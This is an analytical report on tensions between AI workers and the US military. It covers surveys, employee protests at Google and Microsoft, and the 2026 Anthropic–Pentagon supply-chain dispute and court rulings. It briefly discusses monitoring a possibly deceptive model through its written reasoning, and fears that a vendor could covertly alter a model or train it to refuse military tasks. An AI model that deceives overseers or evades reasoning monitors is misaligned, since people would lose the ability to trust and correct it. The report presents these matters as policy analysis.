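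These surveys are out of date. They ended before ChatGPT came out, and years before AI labs put large language models on classified networks. Respondents in 2020 were thinking about drone footage and headsets, and nobody asked them about "any lawful use" clauses or models that can search through millions of people's data. To learn what AI workers think in 2026, researchers would need to ask a random sample of staff at the labs that now supply the Pentagon, and at Anthropic, about these issues. Protest letters can't replace such a survey because they only record the views of people who chose to sign.

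### What officers thought of the machines

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw many of their future generals and admirals. His survey tested something close to the stereotype that warfighters are reckless and want AI without limits.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment in which military officers each rated nine scenarios on a scale from "strongly distrust" to "strongly trust". Each scenario combined several features at random, so comparing the average ratings shows how much each feature matters. One officer might read about a fully autonomous strike system with few errors and no outside oversight, and then about a supervised system that only collects intelligence. Nearly 100 usable responses produced more than 800 ratings. The officers were a convenience sample,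 so they don't represent the US military as a whole.

The officers were fairly skeptical of AI. They trusted it more when it was not used to kill, when humans supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. Their trust dropped sharply when a machine carried out lethal strikes autonomously. They also preferred systems that protected civilians and friendly troops, helped the mission and complied with international law. They preferred human oversight even when they read that rivals such as China or Russia were adopting similar technology. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports similar results for AI that helps with strategic decisions.

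One officer wanted accuracy above 95% "for strike systems without a human to hold accountable". Another would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. Many engineers would probably object to that trade, but it still sets a limit on civilian deaths.

Younger people in uniform may be less cautious about AI. In November 2023, Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if the system contributed most to the mission.

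A later study measured cadets' behavior in a task as well as their stated attitudes. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025. Participants identified a target in an imaginary military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

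This design can catch two opposite mistakes. Automation bias means relying too much on a machine, for example by dropping a correct answer because an algorithm disagrees. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. As an example of algorithm aversion, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

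The cadets made better use of the advice than the public did. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training and exposure to AI helped, but their experiment can't prove it. Cadets have never had to make such a decision in combat, where time is short and the advice may come from systems like those US forces have used against Iran.

These studies count against the stereotype, at least for the officers and cadets who took part. They don't show that the Pentagon will be equally careful, because a cautious colonel may still have to use a system that someone more senior has rushed into service.

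The studies also provide very little evidence about what officers think of engineers. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and separates this from judgments about rightful conduct. He varied how the military used the AI, what happened as a result and who oversaw it, but not who built it. An officer could trust a well-tested system even if he considers the company that built it disloyal. But distrust of a company extends to its system when an official suspects the company of sabotage, as Emil Michael did when he warned of backdoors in Anthropic's model.

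Direct data on officers' opinions of technologists are scarce. *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (Voss and Ryseff, 2022) compares the language of official documents from both sides. The two cultures differed most on sense of duty and greatly on hierarchy, but were closer on innovation and closest on "clan" culture, which emphasizes belonging to a group. Because official documents show the values an organization wants its members to have, this comparison doesn't measure whether officers trust technologists.

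More recent work has focused on the technology. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) surveyed national security professionals as part of a project on how policymakers, military planners and technical experts see the risks of advanced AI. The project's stated aims cover timelines, thresholds and the chance of losing control of AI, not opinions of the people who build it.

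### Values, knowledge or mistaken beliefs?

Participants in a discussion at the Hoover Institution identified three divides: between the military and the people it protects, between the training of leaders in Washington and in Silicon Valley, and between generations. The surveys offer some evidence on the first two.

Technologists and the military differ in values, but less than the public argument suggests. The researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues rated managing the risks of US-China competition over AI at 1.77 out of 3 for importance, against 2.52 among the American public. The researchers may have doubted that companies and governments could manage those risks, but the difference is large. In the CSET survey, greater foreign threats would have made 40% of the engineers who already felt positive about Pentagon work more willing to do it, but only 9% of those who felt negative. Officials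 may therefore win over few skeptics by talking about China.

The two sides seem closer on autonomous killing than the stereotypes suggest. Most engineers dislike it, and the war college officers trusted it least. Their reasons may differ. An engineer may think no machine should make such a decision, while an officer may want fewer errors and someone to hold responsible. That difference would matter if the machines became accurate enough to satisfy the officer.

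The lack of knowledge is easier to document. Less than 2% of RAND's Silicon Valley respondents had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20% of engineers at defense contractors. Most engineers in the CSET survey knew nothing about specific Pentagon AI projects, and some thought officials knew too little about AI. Captain Calfee had formed a similar impression of a divide in experience from his interviews. Engineers who knew the Pentagon better tended to like its work more, though this may again reflect who chooses to learn about it.

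Mistaken beliefs are harder to measure. In CNAS and the Copia Institute's *The Rocky Relationship Between Washington & Silicon Valley*, nearly 80% of a small group of technology and security professionals rated collaboration between the two communities as poor or very poor, according to Aiken and colleagues. Engineers were much more positive about their own willingness to help. In Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), Brian Schimpf of the defense technology company Anduril said that Silicon Valley believed "the military shouldn't have these technologies". The surveys don't support that claim about most engineers, and Peter Singer of the think tank New America told Axios that the story of a divide was "overblown".

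To properly measure how officers and engineers misjudge each other, researchers would ask each group to predict the other's answers to a set of questions, then compare the predictions with the actual answers. Until someone does this with current AI workers and officers, the size of the perceived gap will remain a guess.

Some suspicions can't be called mistaken. Defense News' *Cultural divide* (2019) reports that Josh Marcuse, then director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, warned that engineers feared officials would describe a project as humanitarian and then use it for targeting or to violate privacy. He didn't think better public relations would fix this. Engineers willing to predict storms for the Pentagon have to trust that it will use their work only for that purpose.

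This evidence suggests that technologists and the military differ more in what they know than in their basic values, though they do disagree about lethal uses, and some mistaken beliefs probably widen the gap. Explaining military work to engineers would help only up to a point, because much of what they would need to know to trust the Pentagon with their work is classified.

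## What have employee protests changed?

Engineers who can't find out how the military uses their work have sometimes tried to stop the work. Since 2018 they have signed open letters, occupied offices and resigned, mostly at Google and Microsoft. A small minority of employees took part each time, and some of the protests were about Israel's armed forces, not the Pentagon.

### Google and Project Maven

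The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help intelligence analysts search drone video. Its algorithms labeled the types of object in the footage so that analysts could focus on possible targets. The algorithms did not select targets or order strikes, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*. Google worked on Project Maven through a little-known contractor, ECS Federal, and tried to conceal its role, The Intercept (2018) reported. Google executives played down the contract as worth only $9 million, while the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

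Some employees learned of Google's work on Project Maven from the press. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," employees wrote in an open letter (quoted by In These Times in *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*). They asked the company to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They were objecting at least partly to where the work might lead. A former employee told the Center for Public Integrity that when colleagues heard about drones, they thought of automatic target recognition and then quickly of targeted killing.

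More than 4,000 people had signed by June 1, 2018, when the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, said the company would not renew the contract, according to Bergen (2018), in *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals*. Several employees had already resigned. Within a week Google published a set of AI principles, which ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This was less than the letter had asked for, since it left room for plenty of other military work. But the principles had some effect. In October Google pulled out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that the deal would be inconsistent with them, as *Google drops out of bidding for massive Pentagon cloud contract* (2018) records. (It may not have given up much, because Bergen had reported in June that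 people already thought Google unlikely to win.)

Maven continued without Google. According to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*, more than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over the work, and Microsoft and Amazon reportedly did. Four years later, the program was still running and the Pentagon was dividing it up, Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*.

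The protest may have changed safety practice more at the Pentagon than at Google. Officials had been discussing whether to tell the military's weapons engineers more clearly that Pentagon policy did not ban autonomous weapons. The Center for Public Integrity found that the dispute over Maven halted that discussion, at least for a while. Officials also asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives and other outsiders, to spend about nine months drafting ethical principles and to hear from critics of military AI. The board's director, Joshua Marcuse, said that the Pentagon had to be "willing to impose some constraints" on itself. This review led to the five principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

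Some of this was public relations. An internal memo from June 2018 said the Pentagon had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative", and the Pentagon's new AI center began with disaster relief, which few engineers would oppose. The Pentagon could also adopt principles without testing its models. Still, officials who wanted engineers to work with them again had a reason to restrain themselves.

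### Microsoft's headset for the Army

In November 2018 Microsoft won a contract worth about $480 million to adapt its HoloLens augmented-reality headset for the US Army. Employees published a letter in February 2019 asking the company to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and create an independent ethics board. The number of signatures eventually grew from a few dozen to a few hundred. The signers objected that the headset's purpose was to make soldiers more lethal, and that people who had worked on HoloLens had never agreed to build a weapon.

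Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, responded to the employees' letter by saying that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedom. Microsoft kept the headset contract, and in 2021 the Army agreed to a production deal worth up to about $22 billion. The protest had no visible effect on any safety practice. Some soldiers who tried the headset in a 2022 field test got headaches, eyestrain and nausea. The military's ordinary test and evaluation found these problems, which were not the kind the letter was about.

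### Project Nimbus and Microsoft's Israeli customer

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to supply Israel's government with data centers and cloud services. The contract bars both companies from shutting the service down or denying it to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google says it does not direct the work at sensitive or classified military tasks. Breese notes that training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Google's cloud AI tools, including face detection and object tracking, were available to Israel's defense ministry.

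In April 2024, employees demanding an end to Nimbus occupied Google offices in New York and California for several hours. Google fired 28 people the next day and about twenty more soon afterward, saying they had disrupted the workplace. It kept the contract. Under the contract's terms, the protesters could gain little, because Google had promised not to cut off any government customer and so couldn't easily enforce a new restriction on one.

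Microsoft's contracts gave it more freedom to act. In October 2024 the company fired Hossam Nasr, an engineer who had helped start a campaign against its Israeli military work, the day after he organized a vigil for Gaza on its campus. The campaign had little success until August 2025, when newspapers reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft ordered a review, which found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. In September the company disabled some cloud storage and AI services for the unit, but it kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

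Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a company enforcing a limit on a military customer that was already using its product. Microsoft could do so because its terms of service banned mass surveillance of civilians and it still controlled the servers. Employees had kept attention on the issue, but reporters supplied the evidence, much like the "fire alarms" in Feaver's theory. Microsoft relied on its own business records and didn't read the customer's data. An AI lab whose model runs on a classified network would find it much harder to do the same.

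### Google drops its weapons pledge

Google's staff could point to other promises besides the company's 2018 principles. According to DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, the 2014 agreement to sell the company, now Google's main AI lab, to Google ruled out military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that on February 4, 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance.

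Hassabis later said that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with democratic governments. He said the principles had not changed and had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objects in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that nobody can argue their way out of it later. He has a point about the wording, because the old text named things that Google would not build, while the new one required managers to weigh each case.

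### The letters and resignations of 2026

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its two bans, about 250 people at Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. They asked him to stop any deal that allowed the uses Anthropic had banned. Some of them also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Turner, who organized the petition, also wrote a 25-page proposal for a contract that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. It required human control over each use of force, with a neutral auditor to check compliance. It also barred the military from using Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. A seven-person review body could give only advice and could delay a contract by no more than ten days. If managers overruled it, Google's AI staff would learn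 of this in a yearly report. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy people. By Turner's account, they sent him to junior colleagues and never gave him an assessment.

The earlier letters had mostly asked companies to stop doing something, while Turner asked for specific checks on work that would go ahead. He admits that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. He gives one side of an argument and leaves out private conversations that might support or undermine his account.

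In late April, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Google still signed a classified contract that lets the Pentagon use the company's models for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree in it that the AI is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human control. But the contract gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought the limits were unenforceable and weaker than those in OpenAI's contract. OpenAI had faced a larger backlash, including a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Its CEO, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy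 and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, a quarter of the number in 2018, even though the company had grown a lot since then. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position. She also said Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, and had closed mailing lists and an internal social network that staff had used to organize.

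Turner left on June 9. René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on security, also resigned that month. He called himself a pacifist who would not work for armed forces engaged in offensive warfare, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). He also complained that top managers had decided on the Pentagon deal without internal debate. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that multiple employees had publicly said they left because of the deal. In October two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned, and the BBC spoke to others who had left or were about to.

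Those who left didn't all have the same complaint. Liguori, who had worked on electricity grids, objected to Google's contracts with both the US and Israeli militaries. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she said that Google's technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". More oversight might not have satisfied her or Mayrhofer.

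Kirsch's complaint was closer to a safety argument. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"), a Chinese summary of his BBC interview (王, 2026), he said that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI responsibly in classified settings, and that the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its models. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune of "huge risks" in supplying general-purpose models that nobody had specifically trained or evaluated for weapons or surveillance.

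Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Google's plans for catching a deceptive model depend partly on monitoring that reasoning. Turner pointed out that Google's staff can't read it on a classified network, and he doubts that the military will have trained people to do so. He is guessing about how the Pentagon set up the system. But it would be useful for testers to ask whether trained people monitor the reasoning, and the Pentagon could answer without giving up any control over operations.

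Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles and acceptable use policy. It said it also gives staff safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. According to AskFuzz's *Google director quits over military AI contract*, a spokesperson had earlier told Business Insider that the company was "proud" to support national security, and that it still believed nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon was only getting "API access", meaning that the Pentagon's software sends requests to a model that Google supplies. Turner thinks this is misleading if the model runs on the military's own servers, where Google can't check the requests. Google didn't claim in any of these answers that it could see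 what the military does with its models on classified networks.

The protesters won one concession. Google's employees had signed agreements never to disparage the company, even after leaving, and Liguori broke hers by speaking to the press. Breese reported that a Google executive told UK staff in November that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against people who criticize it after they leave. That should make it a little easier for former employees in Britain to describe safety problems in public.

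### Did the protests win safeguards?

There is evidence that employee protests can lead to new rules. Protests led Google to adopt its 2018 principles, which lasted almost seven years, and helped to prompt the Pentagon's own ethics review. The principles may also have had a lasting effect on Google's decisions. In February 2026, a year after dropping its weapons pledge, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, following an internal ethics review. It officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes.

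The evidence that protests make working military systems safer is much weaker. None of these protests is known to have led to better testing, monitoring or red-teaming of a system that soldiers use. The successful ones mostly led a company to stay out of a project or leave it, and a company that isn't involved in a project can't improve it.

Protest also seems to have become less effective. Maven was a separate project with a small contract, so Google could drop it without losing much, and an engineer could refuse to work on it. But students and intelligence analysts use the same basic version of Gemini, Google's large AI model, so an engineer who improves it may also be improving a military tool and can't opt out of only that part. Refusing had also become riskier for Google by April 2026, because its competitors had accepted similar terms and the government had punished Anthropic for rejecting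 them.

### Where the work went

Maven is good evidence for the claim that protest just moves the work to other companies. Something similar may have happened after Microsoft's restriction in 2025, when the Israeli unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon's servers. Turner himself says that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon regardless of what Google did.

It's less clear that the replacements had fewer objections. Microsoft took on Maven work and soon faced its own protest over the headset. No one seems to have shown that the new suppliers built something less safe, either. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, warned in 2018 that without the best engineers the military would pay "somebody who is far less capable" for a worse product, and that the mistakes could endanger troops. That was a reasonable prediction, but he was also trying to recruit those engineers.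 Testing it would require comparing the error rates of Maven's software before and after Google left, and no public comparison exists.

### Who leaves and who stays

Another worry is that protest removes the people most likely to speak up about safety. The departures of 2026 seem at first to fit this pattern. Turner studied how to make AI systems behave as intended, Mayrhofer worked on security, and Kirsch was worried about oversight. If people like them keep leaving, those who remain may be less inclined to question a rushed deployment.

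But there is no sign that any of the three worked on the Pentagon contract, so the military project may never have had the judgment that Google lost. Most of the people who signed the April letter also appear to have stayed. CSET's 2020 survey found that only 7% of AI professionals felt extremely negative about Pentagon AI work, so most of the workforce would still be available even if that whole group refused it. And an engineer who objects to military work isn't necessarily a more careful tester than, for example, one with a brother in the infantry, who might be the most demanding of all.

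Skeptics may also avoid military projects, which may be one reason people with experience of Pentagon-funded work viewed it more favorably in the same survey. Companies push critics out as well. Google fired about fifty people over protests against Nimbus, and Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched. Employees who have seen others fired over a political protest might hesitate to report a technical fault in a military product, even though Google says it protects people who raise concerns.

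Hassabis has argued for staying. He told a biographer that he had given up trying to bind Google with formal safeguards and had chosen to build trust, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up. Turner replies that being at the table produced no binding limit in the April contract, though he allows that it may have averted something worse. Outsiders can't tell which of them is right without knowing how often staff on military projects raised safety problems before and after the resignations, and what managers did about them. The idea that protest reduces safety expertise in military AI is plausible but unproven.

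### Do suppliers walk out?

Defense officials concluded from Maven that a company whose employees protest may abandon a project halfway. Some called Google "unpatriotic" in 2018. In March 2026, some officials still hesitated to rely on Google and feared that it could "bow out again", according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. The employees who signed the court brief for Anthropic had added to the officials' concern.

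Events support this fear only in part. Google left Maven while the program was far from complete, but it did so by declining to renew its contract, not by breaking it. It withdrew from the cloud bidding and the drone contest before winning either contract. Microsoft kept supplying the Army after the headset protest. Microsoft's 2025 restriction came closest to a walkout because it interrupted a service that a military customer was using, but it affected one Israeli unit and followed evidence of a specific breach.

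In 2026 Google went ahead despite the letters and resignations. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Gemini was still in the Pentagon's general AI portal at the end of August, when officials added Grok and ChatGPT. An official who expected Google to give in to its staff again would have been wrong so far, but a few months is a short test, and another company might behave differently.

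Emil Michael has said that the Pentagon will "never again" rely on a single AI provider, and in May it announced classified-network agreements with eight companies. Having several suppliers is a sensible precaution against a walkout. It would also have helped in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where the government ended the relationship. In late October it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement for Claude (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

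## What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a security risk. Nothing in the Pentagon's file from before late February describes the company that way. Much of what happened between late February and the declaration is public because Anthropic sued and the government had to hand over its file. The fullest account is the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts.

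### From clearance to ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In June 2025 the government approved it for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August the company agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare applied to the Pentagon throughout.

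The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed each other arguments and draft contract language. Amodei's reasons were largely technical. He argued that Claude was unreliable as a weapon, that surveillance law had gaps, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On January 15, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.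 He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic also gave a moral reason, saying that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Better engineering could eventually make Claude reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, but it wouldn't change anyone's values. An official who heard both reasons might fairly have wondered whether Anthropic would lift its ban once the model improved.

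Meanwhile, the argument was becoming public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Hegseth's AI strategy of the same month had a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". News stories quoted him as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both complained in their emails about the "noise".

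Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and never called it unsafe or compromised. He said the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it. Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what it considers essential to national security. The two threats don't fit together well, since the government would have little reason to compel the supply of a product it considered too dangerous to keep.

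Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, not private companies, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered the Pentagon to designate it. He also told all military contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to defense. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to do that.

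Several agencies cut off Claude within days. One message inside the State Department told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

### The Michael memorandum

Michael finished a four-page memo giving the reasons for the designation on Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the order. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. He told the court that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization.

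In the memo, Michael explains how an argument about terms became a judgment of character. He wrote that the risk had grown from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. By his account, the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when it asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He said Anthropic then used the talks for its own publicity and grew "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he wrote, its leaders questioned how the military had used Claude during an operation.

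The evidence for these complaints is uneven. Anthropic did insist on limits, but that was the original disagreement. The complaint about an "approval role" came from a disputed conversation on December 4 about exceptions to the two bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei did argue his case in public, but so did Hegseth. One unnamed executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and Amodei assured the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to it.

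None of these complaints is about how well Claude worked. The two men's emails also contained little about trust. The government's lawyers pointed to one passage, but Lin noted that Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon in that passage.

Officials may also have been less suspicious than they claimed. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defense. Lin concluded that the security rationale was a pretext and that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She thought the government had negotiated by email while it threatened the company and then punished it in public.

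If Lin is right that officials didn't believe their own warnings, the case is better evidence of how a government can use the language of distrust than of what real distrust does. Officials may also have differed in what they believed. Hegseth could have sincerely thought Anthropic was disloyal while Michael was willing to settle for a signature.

### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon had a better argument than the one in Michael's memo. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. A vendor that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. A unit whose software won't perform a lawful task faces the same problem whether the supplier acted out of malice or conscience. In April,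 acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belonged to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

Anthropic can't alter a model that the Pentagon has already deployed, but it shapes every new version during training. The military will want those new versions because AI models go out of date quickly. A company that objects to certain uses could train its next model to refuse them through ordinary safety training, without any hidden code. Anthropic had also called its two limits essential to its founding purpose, so an official could reasonably expect it to build those limits into its models eventually.

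Not renewing Anthropic's own contract might not have been enough, because prime contractors also built Claude into products for the Pentagon. Even Lawfare, a legal publication that found serious problems with the designation, accepted that from the government's perspective Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

These arguments call for different remedies, though. A supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause gives up its contractual veto, but it could still secretly alter its model. The government told the San Francisco court that it feared secret changes "regardless of" its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have escaped the designation by accepting Hegseth's terms on February 27. The worry about secret changes also applies to OpenAI, Google and every other lab that trains models for the military, and the government conceded that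 Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

### The case for Anthropic

On a classified network, Anthropic could neither see nor stop a breach of the two limits. If it learned of one, it could only complain, sue or decline to supply the next model, so calling the limits a "veto" overstates its power.

Officials had also worked under the limits for two years. The Pentagon was free to decide later that it needed broader terms, but that would be a reason to change suppliers, not to conclude that the existing one was dangerous.

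Anthropic, which knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude failed, also said the model wasn't reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. A jet engine maker can likewise refuse to approve an engine above a certain temperature without trying to command the air force. The Pentagon might answer that the engine maker should state the limit and let the pilot decide whether to exceed it. But a pilot has a temperature gauge, whereas a language model gives no equally dependable sign that it is about to make a mistake.

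Anthropic's offers to help the Pentagon move to another supplier are probably the best evidence against the sabotage theory, because a company that planned to subvert the Pentagon's systems would want to stay in them.

The penalty was also far larger than the loss of a customer. Just Security, a national security law site, found no public record of the Pentagon ever using the 2010 supply chain law against any company, and thought that designating an American company was unprecedented. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it.

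### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth's designation relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it under each law in a different court. On March 9, it sued in San Francisco over the 2010 law and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition that court.

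On March 26, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. Under the two rulings, agencies other than the Pentagon could keep using Claude, but defense contractors could use it only outside their Pentagon work.

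The final rulings came four weeks apart.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act in the definition | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Must the conduct be hostile or covert? | Yes | No |
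| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Judge struck down the designation | Court upheld the exclusion, 2-1 |

Lin held that the 2010 law covers covert acts and hacks, and that openly insisting on contract terms is neither. She wrote that a vendor doesn't become an adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions, even if this leads the Pentagon to doubt its trustworthiness. She also faulted the procedure, because the Pentagon had given Congress no account of the milder measures it considered, and Anthropic saw the reasons for its designation only after it sued. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. The company lost only one of its main claims, that the president had exceeded his powers.

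Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse a task the Pentagon wants done is manipulating the model to deny a function, whatever its reasons.

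Judge Katsas wrote that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority responded to the point that nobody can alter a deployed model remotely by saying that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This could happen without a remote switch, because a model trained to refuse certain requests would refuse them on its own.

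The Pentagon thus lost under the law that required it to show something like bad character and won under the law that did not. Katsas did accept a prediction about Anthropic's behavior, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions, as reported by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. But that fear follows from the limits Anthropic had stated openly, and officials could hold it even if they believed everything the company told them.

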